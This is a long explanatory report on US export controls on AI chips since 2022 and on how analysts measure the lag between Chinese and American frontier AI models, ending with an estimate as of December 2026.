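# How China could overtake the United States in frontier AI despite export controls

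## What do the export controls restrict, and what would count as China overtaking?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the sale to China of chips used to build advanced AI and of the machines that make those chips. Under these export controls, a seller must get a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the US Commerce Department, before shipping certain goods. For the best chips, the agency has mostly applied a "presumption of denial", which means it rejects applications by default. Chinese developers have nonetheless kept their best models within months of the best American ones. Whether they could take the lead depends partly on the scope of the controls, which cover only some of what a developer needs.

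### What a developer needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Developing one takes four main inputs: compute, algorithms, data and researchers. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run models. Algorithms are the model's design and the procedure by which it learns. Data is the text, code, images and worked problems it learns from. Researchers choose among these and look for better ones. The inputs can partly replace one another. A better algorithm achieves the same capability with less compute, a gain in what is called algorithmic efficiency. A developer short of good data can train on the answers of a more capable model, a method known as distillation.

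AI developers use compute for training, experiments and serving users. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips at once. Between the big training runs, researchers run experiments, most of them much smaller, to find out which ideas to use in the next run. The rest of the compute goes to serving, which takes more as the number of users and the length of the answers grow. These uses compete for the same chips. A country with a small stock could in principle put most of it into one training run and match the best model in the world, but it could offer that model to far fewer people. Having more chips therefore does not guarantee having the better model, though a developer with few chips will run fewer experiments before each training run and earn less from users to pay for the next one.

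Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that "chip" can mean either a single piece of silicon, called a die, or the finished package, which may hold several dies. In an AI chip, the logic die does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it store data and send it to the logic die through thousands of tiny wires. A single logic die cannot be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers now put several into one package. The Blackwell chip from Nvidia, the leading American designer, joins two large logic dies with eight stacks of memory.

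The number of arithmetic circuits that fit on a die depends heavily on the process node, or generation of manufacturing, such as "7 nm" or "5 nm". Later nodes fit more transistors into the same area. Factories print the circuits with light, and the finest lines require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines. China cannot buy those, so its factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Every factory also loses some dies to defects, and the share that works, called the yield, falls steeply as dies get larger.

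Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia H100, which began shipping in 2022. *Diversion and resale* (Epoch AI, 2026) bases the conversion on how many 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second. The most powerful chip from the Chinese company Huawei, the Ascend 950DT, can perform about a thousand trillion, roughly half as many as the H100, so two of them count as about one H100e.

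H100e measures peak theoretical speed and ignores memory and software. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than their H100e count suggests, because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. The count can also understate a chip's usefulness. Arithmetic speed usually limits how fast a model processes a user's question, but memory speed limits how fast it generates the answer, because the chip must repeatedly fetch the model's parameters from memory. A chip with weak arithmetic and fast memory can therefore be more useful for serving models than its H100e count implies, which the American rules were slow to reflect.

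### What each rule restricted, and what it left open

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule required licences for advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and goods bound for Chinese supercomputers. It also restricted equipment, and help from Americans, for Chinese factories that make advanced logic chips (16 or 14 nm and below) or advanced memory. Licence applications involving Chinese-owned factories faced a presumption of denial. The rule also covered certain chips made in foreign factories, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's best products in Taiwan. The agency cited concerns about weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses.

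The chip half of the rule had a gap almost from the start, because it covered only chips that were both fast at arithmetic and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, essentially an H100 with slower links. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s, according to an analysis on The Republic of Agora (2025), and reportedly trained an earlier model on Nvidia A100s it had stockpiled before the rule took effect. When companies complained about the short notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

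In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped its test of links between chips. The new rule, summarised in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), required a licence for any chip that exceeded either the old speed threshold or a new limit on performance density, which is roughly speed per unit of die area. The density limit makes it harder to get round the speed threshold by using a larger number of small dies. Sellers also now needed a licence to supply any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

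This ended legal sales of the H800, and Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits. Richard Windsor, an analyst cited by Mobile World Live, estimated that the H20 had 14 per cent of the top chip's processing power. But its fast memory made it useful for serving models. Chinese companies could also still rent computing power from data centres in third countries, as the agency only asked for public comments on the practice.

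On 2 December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software tools (*Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations, including Chinese factories and toolmakers, to the Entity List, its register of parties that face special licence requirements. Its stated aims were to slow China's development of advanced AI that could change warfare and to impair the growth of a domestic chip industry. Some HBM stayed eligible for a licence exception, and the H20 chip, which has HBM inside its package, remained on sale. Huawei had also built up a large stock of Samsung memory by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects it to have been using up the remainder in 2026.

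On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence, as did any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth (Nvidia, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the requirement also covered AMD's MI308. The new test was how fast a chip could move data, which was the H20's strength. Washington reversed course in July and Nvidia received some licences in August, but Beijing then restricted imports of H20s and Nvidia sold few of them.

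Another gap appeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration had issued the rule in its last days, creating a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips and controls on the trained parameters of certain models. The announcement raised the question of whether Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to acquire Blackwell chips without a licence (Quartz, 2026). In guidance of 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that the licence requirement for such subsidiaries was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. The agency evidently felt a need to restate the requirement a year later, though it may have been clear on paper.

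January 2026 brought a loosening. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation:

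TPP of an H100 ≈ 2,000 trillion operations per second × 8 bits ≈ 16,000

The limit is 21,000, and memory bandwidth must stay below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 has the same arithmetic performance as the H100, about seven times that of the H20, and more memory than the H100. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what its maker has shipped to customers in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the buyer must screen who uses them remotely. Faster chips such as Blackwell stayed under the presumption of denial. By late May, the agency had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government had yet to approve the imports, according to MLex's *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay* (2026).

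Throughout these changes, Chinese companies could still rent access abroad to chips they could not buy. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that this was generally legal. The latest rule, announced in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to stop this. It requires a licence when a seller knows that chips are for a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP of computing power. That threshold, described in the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Smaller rentals are still allowed, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

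All six measures target compute. They don't restrict algorithms, data or researchers, except through limits on chipmaking technology and on Americans who help Chinese chip factories. The Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters was the only attempt to go further, and the agency rescinded it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* lists research, open-source technology and training for Chinese staff among the things that stayed open to China.

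### What overtaking would mean

A claim that China has overtaken the United States could mean that China has the best released model, the best model including unreleased ones, or the most total capacity to run AI. That capacity depends on how many chips a country has and how many copies of a model it can run at once. A country could have the best released model and still be far behind in capacity.

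In this report, China overtakes the United States when a Chinese developer has the world's most capable released AI model, by a broad measure, for longer than one round of releases. Only released models are compared because outsiders can't test the others. A broad measure combines many tests into a single score, as the Epoch Capabilities Index does, so a Chinese lead in coding or mathematics alone would not count. Developers release models at different times, so a company can be ahead for a few weeks merely because its rivals' next models are not out yet. Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, usually leaves about six months between major releases, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A Chinese lead therefore counts only if it continues after the American companies release their next models.

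Comparing only released models could misstate who is ahead. An American company might finish a stronger model and use it only for its own research, in which case a Chinese lead among released models would overstate China's position. A Chinese company could hide a lead in the same way. A hidden model would matter most if it were speeding up work on its successor, because the comparison would then leave out the fastest progress.

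Total computing capacity also matters, because an army or industry that relies on AI needs to run many copies at once. A country with the second-best model and far more chips might get more out of AI than the country with the best model. American officials have worried about both model quality and total capacity. The December 2024 package aimed to slow the development of advanced AI in China, and the agency says the conditions in the January 2026 rule are meant to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. Capacity also affects who has the best model, because it makes more experiments and income possible. To build the best model, a country with much less capacity would have to concentrate its chips or use them better.

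Chinese developers have several routes to the lead. They can run their models on chips that Huawei designs and SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes with DUV machines. They can buy American chips, legally where both governments allow it and from smugglers where they do not, or rent them in data centres abroad. Better algorithms would let them get more from the chips they have, and distillation lets them train their models on the outputs of American ones. They can also draw on China's researchers, electricity and capital, none of which the chip rules restrict.

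## How is the gap between American and Chinese models measured?

When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, observers disagreed about how far it was behind the best American models. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, wrote that it had overturned the conventional view that the gap was six to eight months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that it was at least four months behind, and more likely six. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests analysts choose and how they convert a difference in scores into time.

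### Looking back and looking forward

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure the gap in time. The backward-looking lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present capability. The two are equal if the follower retraces the leader's progress at the same pace. If the leader has just sped up and the follower has not, the forward-looking lag is longer. The forward-looking lag is a forecast, so it depends on assumptions about future compute and talent. Most published estimates measure the backward-looking lag.

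Irregular release dates make both uncertain. The measured lag grows by a day each day between Chinese releases, then drops when a new model comes out. American releases also bunch together. *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026), by the model-testing company Artificial Analysis, describes July launches by SpaceXAI (xAI's successor), OpenAI, Meta and Moonshot. Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's K3 third on its main index, behind two models released 7 and 37 days earlier. If Moonshot had released K3 on 8 June, it would have ranked first until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 the next day.

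Analysts commonly estimate the lag in one of two ways. The first is to find the American models that score just below and just above the Chinese model, and count the months between each one's release and the Chinese model's. The weaker American model usually gives too long a lag and the stronger one too short a lag. The second is to fit a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Trend lines reduce the effect of chance differences in release dates, but they also hide a real jump by a single model.

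### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the best-known attempt at a broad measure of AI capability. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, using item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. A plain average would mislead because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models have been tested on all of them.

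The method gives each model one number, its capability *C*. It gives each benchmark two: a difficulty *D*, which is the capability at which a model would score 50 per cent, and a slope *α*, which is how sharply scores rise around that point. The formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 155.5 should score 63 per cent on it, and a model with a capability of 160 should score 73 per cent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, the two models should score 97 and 98 per cent. The difference in capability is the same, but the scores differ by 10 percentage points on the harder benchmark and only 1 on the easier one. As the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test is most sensitive to capabilities close to its difficulty.

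Epoch AI uses the scores to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. It can put different benchmarks on one scale because some models have been tested on several of them. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*. But when the index began, Epoch AI found that a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of task that a model could complete.

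The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-point gap should correspond to about six months. This conversion can be inaccurate when progress is uneven. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points since January 2026. At 14 points a year, that would be a lag of seven months, but the paper measured four.

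A single number also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. A model that is excellent at coding and poor at mathematics can have the same ECI as one that is fairly good at both.

### Percentages, votes and weighted averages

Some of the smallest published gaps are expressed as percentages. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index used ratings from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7 per cent (reported in Rogelberg, 2026, *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*).

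The 39-point gap is more informative than the 2.7 per cent figure. Under the standard formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead implies that voters prefer the leader's answer about 56 per cent of the time. The 2.7 per cent figure depends on the scale's arbitrary starting point. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would shrink it to 1.6 per cent without changing any of the predicted votes. Arena also measures which answers voters prefer, and a voter may not notice that one of two plausible answers to a hard question is wrong.

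Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the performance gap at 6 per cent in June 2026, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) links the fall to Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2, which had topped a coding ranking. A percentage gap doesn't convert to a fixed number of months. A 6 per cent shortfall could represent a long time on a benchmark near its ceiling, but a few weeks on one where scores are rising quickly.

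The measured gap varies with the method used, even on a single date. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, used three data sources covering 447 models and found gaps ranging from 1.4 to 6.8 per cent in March 2026.

In July 2026, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index was a weighted average of nine benchmarks. scaling01 objects that 58 per cent of the weight went to coding problems and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools, and that the index does not adjust for each benchmark's difficulty. On this view, the index measures everyday usefulness well but general capability poorly.

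Artificial Analysis also changes its tests as models improve, so scores from different months are often not comparable. *Aufholjagd: Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (Schock, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 57 in July and 44 on the version of the tests used in October. Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 that month, three points behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. By early November, Artificial Analysis was using another version, which Raschka describes as giving equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. In December, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the model's score at 46 or 47, 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The lower score is probably due to the new tests, but newer American models may also have contributed to the wider gap.

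### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests. In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the frontier. The suite had nine benchmarks in five domains:

| Benchmark | Domain | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
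|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 96% | 94% | 99% |
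| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 97% | 92% | 100% |

DeepSeek's model did about as well as the American ones in science and competition mathematics, but much worse on three other tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond consists of 285 difficult hacking challenges. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of abstract puzzles, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. A developer could not easily have trained its model on PortBench or that version of ARC-AGI-2.

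CAISI combines the results using a simpler method related to the ECI. The method estimates a difficulty for each task instead of each benchmark and has no slopes, so the chance of success depends only on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. Each 200-point increase in a model's score triples its odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which gives GPT-5.5 more than ten times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it more than nine times in ten.

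DeepSeek's own results pointed to a lag of about two months. CAISI reproduced the company's score on GPQA-Diamond, so the disagreement was mostly about which tests to count. CAISI says it committed to its tests in advance, which guards against selecting them based on their results. This precaution matters because CAISI's parent department also administers the export controls.

### Kimi K3 on each measure

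In its launch announcement for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI placed the model behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. It published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and none tested hacking or advanced mathematics in any depth.

K3's best result was first place in Arena's front-end coding ranking, where people judge how web pages look. It finished ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol there, and it beat Opus 4.8 in the broader text ranking, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline goes well beyond this evidence, because front-end coding is a narrow skill and Opus 4.8 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

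Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its own index, compared with 56 for Opus 4.8, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Fable 5. Opus 4.8 came out 49 days before K3, and Fable 5 37 days before. scaling01 therefore estimated a backward-looking lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, with a central estimate of about 1.5. Trend lines gave a lag of 2.9 months.

Using the ECI, the same analyst estimated a lag more than three times as long. K3 scored 155.5, between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months by trend lines. One reason is that K3 still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems.

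The 155.5 is an unofficial score that scaling01 calculated from Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's own, which together cover far fewer than 41 benchmarks. Its 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2, a range equal to nearly four months of progress at 14 points a year. The data are therefore consistent with a lag of anywhere from three to six and a half months. Even so, the ECI figure is a better guide to who has the most capable model than the Artificial Analysis figure, because it accounts for difficulty and does not rely on hand-picked weights.

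scaling01 estimated the forward-looking lag by asking when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organisations on 7 April 2026. The Chinese trend line reaches that level on 7 March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview's release, with a 90 per cent range of 8.7 to 14.4 months. This estimate relies on a score of 161 for Mythos Preview, converted from Anthropic's internal version of the index. hugobowne, in *Epoch AI*, warns that the internal and public scores are not directly comparable, as few results link the two. Using Fable 5 as the target instead would cut the lag to less than nine months, because it scored almost the same, at 160, but went on general release two months after Mythos Preview.

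If scaling01's trend lines continued, Chinese models would pass American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027, but never on the ECI.

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), used two tests to measure K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of them, ExploitBench, covers 41 flaws in the software Chrome uses to run code from web pages. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

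The other test simulated an attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 got to step 17 of 32, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the best American models to step 28.5. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest models in earlier testing had completed it in six and seven. The evaluators did not convert these results into a gap in months, but the results do show that K3 was much further behind in hacking than in designing web pages.

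### Why a published gap may be too small

Developers can train their models on the kinds of task found in well-known benchmarks. scaling01 suspects that Chinese developers do this for the Artificial Analysis index, whose tests are prominent and easy to train for. Developers also exaggerate their results. SPAR compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores and found the self-reported ones five percentage points higher, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. This exaggeration should therefore mostly cancel out when the two countries' models are compared. But SPAR's comparison would not detect training for a public test, because an independent evaluator running the same test would get the same inflated score.

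Private tests are a better check, and K3's results on them are mixed. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that it came second on AA-Briefcase, a test of office work with a fully private set of tasks, scoring 1,543 to Fable 5's 1,574. That result is hard to explain by benchmark targeting alone. But a security researcher quoted by Mowshowitz found K3 worse than the American model Grok 4.5 on most of his company's own tests. Some of K3's strength may also come from distillation, though that would not make its scores false.

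Comparing only released models can understate an American lead. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Counting Mythos Preview as the frontier from April puts K3 more than three months behind, regardless of the gap on the Artificial Analysis index. scaling01 also argues that American companies test their models for safety more thoroughly before release, which could add another month. Any unreleased Chinese models would offset some of this, but there is less public evidence of them.

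A model can also score higher by writing more. Moonshot AI ran all its tests of K3 at maximum reasoning effort, the setting at which the model works longest before answering, according to the footnotes to its *Kimi K3* model card. Mowshowitz thinks K3 typically used many more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests.

This probably does not explain K3's rank on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis also ran Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol at their maximum settings, and K3 cost $0.94 per task, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. The objection is stronger for AA-Briefcase, where K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 and took nearly an hour per task. Long answers are a particular problem for a developer short of chips, and most capability scores don't account for them.

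### Why a published gap may be too large

An evaluator's choice of tests can also work against Chinese models. CAISI gives its five domains equal weight. In the suite for DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each, so each of those benchmarks counts as much as all three mathematics contests combined. The model got two of its three worst results on them. Giving them less weight would have produced a shorter lag from the same scores.

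The same pattern appeared in an earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI (2025) found that the Chinese model scored 93.1 per cent on the SMT 2025 mathematics contest, slightly above GPT-5's 91.8, but only 40.0 per cent on the hacking benchmark Cybench, where GPT-5 scored 73.5. Judged on competition mathematics alone, China could have been reported as level. CAISI has a reasonable case for its weights, since leading models now find the mathematics contests so easy that their scores barely differ.

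Test settings can also put a model at a disadvantage. For tasks with many steps, a model works inside a program that gives it tools and keeps track of what it has done. Moonshot ran some of its coding tests of K3 in its own program, Kimi Code, while CAISI ran every model in the same generic program and limited how many tokens each could use. This is fair in that all models face the same conditions, but it can lower the score of a model that was trained for different tools or needs more tokens. CAISI's successful check on GPQA-Diamond doesn't rule this out, because that benchmark consists of single questions.

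Many companies can host an open-weight model, and some do it badly enough to lower its scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own rented chips. K3's weights were not yet public, so CAISI and UK AISI had to work with Moonshot's hosting arrangements and could run only a few tests. They also switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals would not lower their scores. The results therefore compare the models' capabilities, and overstate the advantage an ordinary customer would get from an American model in a cyberattack.

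## How has the gap moved since 2022?

*As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and the first export controls took effect, some experts put the United States three years or more ahead of China. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), whose data begin in January 2023, has never shown a gap nearly that long. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

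That series ends in December 2025, but Epoch AI has since published scores up to early August 2026. The table uses these newer scores to show how long Chinese developers took to match some of the models that set American records. Most scores are uncertain by two or three points either way, so the table lists both the first Chinese model to come within one point and the first to score higher.

| American model | ECI | First Chinese model within one point | First Chinese model to score higher |
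|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | Qwen2-72B, June 2024 (15 months) | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 (18 months) |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.6 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4 months) |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 (5 months) | Qwen3-235B Thinking, July 2025 (7 months) |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 (7 months) | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 (9 months) |
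| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | Qwen 3.6 Plus, March 2026 (8 months) | GLM-5.1, April 2026 (8 months) |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 153.1 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 (6 months) | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 (6 months) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) | 155.1 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (7 months) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (7 months) |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | 156.2 | Kimi K3, July 2026 (5 months) | Kimi K3, July 2026 (5 months) |

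### From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-R1

The longest lag followed GPT-4. In Epoch AI's earlier series, a Chinese model caught up with it in May 2024, after 14 months, and the newer scores move the date to June. Much of the 14 months was OpenAI's lead over everyone, including other American companies. GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year, and Epoch AI notes that no model since has led for much more than three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4 only about three months before Alibaba's Qwen2-72B came within a point of GPT-4.

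Chinese developers gained ground quickly in 2024. In September, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B came within a point of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was three months old. But a week earlier, OpenAI had released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their release had widened the gap between the two countries' best models back to more than seven points.

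DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after o1-mini, and beat that model by three points. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that R1 upended global stock markets, and Chow treats it as the clearest sign that America's lead had shrunk from years to months. Still, R1 was three points short of the full o1, which had come out five weeks earlier. DeepSeek's update nearly caught up with o1 in May, but OpenAI had released o3 six weeks before that.

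### Open-weight models in 2025 and early 2026

In July 2025, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking came within 2.7 points of the best American model, o3-pro, the smallest gap in the record, though only by a few tenths of a point. GPT-5 nearly doubled the gap two weeks later. At the end of the year, Epoch AI reported that no Chinese model had yet surpassed o3, which was by then eight months old.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the gap between open and closed models is a useful cross-check. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. The four-month figure uses a generous definition, under which an open model has caught up if it beats the older closed one in at least 5 per cent of simulated re-runs of the index. Requiring the open model to have the higher score raises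 the average to six months.

Chinese labs released three major models within 17 days in April 2026: Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's model was eight months behind, and its ECI score implies a similar lag, since it was just below the score of GPT-5, which was eight and a half months older. But V4 Pro scored lower than the other two Chinese models. Kimi K2.6, released four days earlier, scored higher than GPT-5 Pro, which was then six months old. Measuring China's lag by DeepSeek alone therefore makes it about two months longer.

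Zhipu's GLM-5.2 followed in June, the month of Bloomberg Intelligence's 6 per cent estimate. But GLM-5.2 scored 152.0 on the ECI, less than Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max had scored in May. The gap between the two countries' best models was nearly nine points at the end of June, slightly wider than at the end of 2025.

### The claims of July 2026

Kimi K3 prompted the boldest claims yet about the gap. Axios said America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk titled his report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China. Chow wrote that the lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks for the first time, though he also quoted Fedasiuk as saying, "I don't think anybody truly knows what's going on." K3's score on the Artificial Analysis index was consistent with a lead of weeks.

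On launch day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably Kimi K3 would do real work. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" with Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in its own announcement, quoted in Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. The Decoder reported that K3 scored about 39 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, while some American models scored close to 90. Mowshowitz pointed out that K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly where the existing trend line for Chinese models predicted.

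By early August, Epoch AI had scored K3 at 157.3, nearly two points above that preliminary figure. Fable 5's score had risen by a similar amount, to 162.5, which left K3 about five points behind. China had been closer to the frontier on the ECI at least twice before. R1 was three points behind the best American model in January 2025, and Qwen3-235B Thinking was slightly closer that July. K3 was a large advance on earlier Chinese models, but American models had reached its level in February or March.

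K3 also lost its third place on the Artificial Analysis index. By mid-September it was ninth, behind new models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI, according to ABC News. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told ABC News that the gap was "narrow and fragile".

### The position in December 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record ECI score of 174. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it the following week. The Chinese score available for comparison is older: K3's 157.3, from early August. At the index's recent rate of 14 points a year, the difference converts to months as follows:

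174 − 157.3 = 16.7 points

16.7 ÷ 14 ≈ 1.2 years, or about 14 months

This estimate of the gap is probably too long, partly because K3 is no longer China's best model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, beat it by 11 points on the same version of the Artificial Analysis tests, and Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November (Willison 2026). Between R1 and K3, the best Chinese score rose by about 12 points a year. At that rate, the best Chinese score would have been about 161 when Fable 5.2 came out, which would make the gap 13 points, or 11 months.

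The conversion rate is also out of date. The best American score rose 11.5 points in the five months between Fable 5 and Fable 5.2, about twice the usual pace. Measuring the lag from the date when American models passed a given score avoids this problem. If K3's 157.3 is still China's best score, the backward-looking lag in early December is nine months, since GPT-5.4 Pro passed that score on 5 March 2026. If the best Chinese score has kept rising at its earlier rate, it would now be 161, which GPT-5.5 Pro passed on 23 April, and the lag would be a little over seven months.

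Seven to nine months is the better estimate of how far behind China is now. The 11 to 14 months from the conversion is closer to an estimate of how long Chinese developers would need to reach a score of 174 if they gained 14 points a year. Both estimates are rough because Epoch AI recalculates all its scores as results come in. Fable 5's score rose by 1.5 points between two versions of the data this summer, and the 174 comes from a later version than K3's 157.3.

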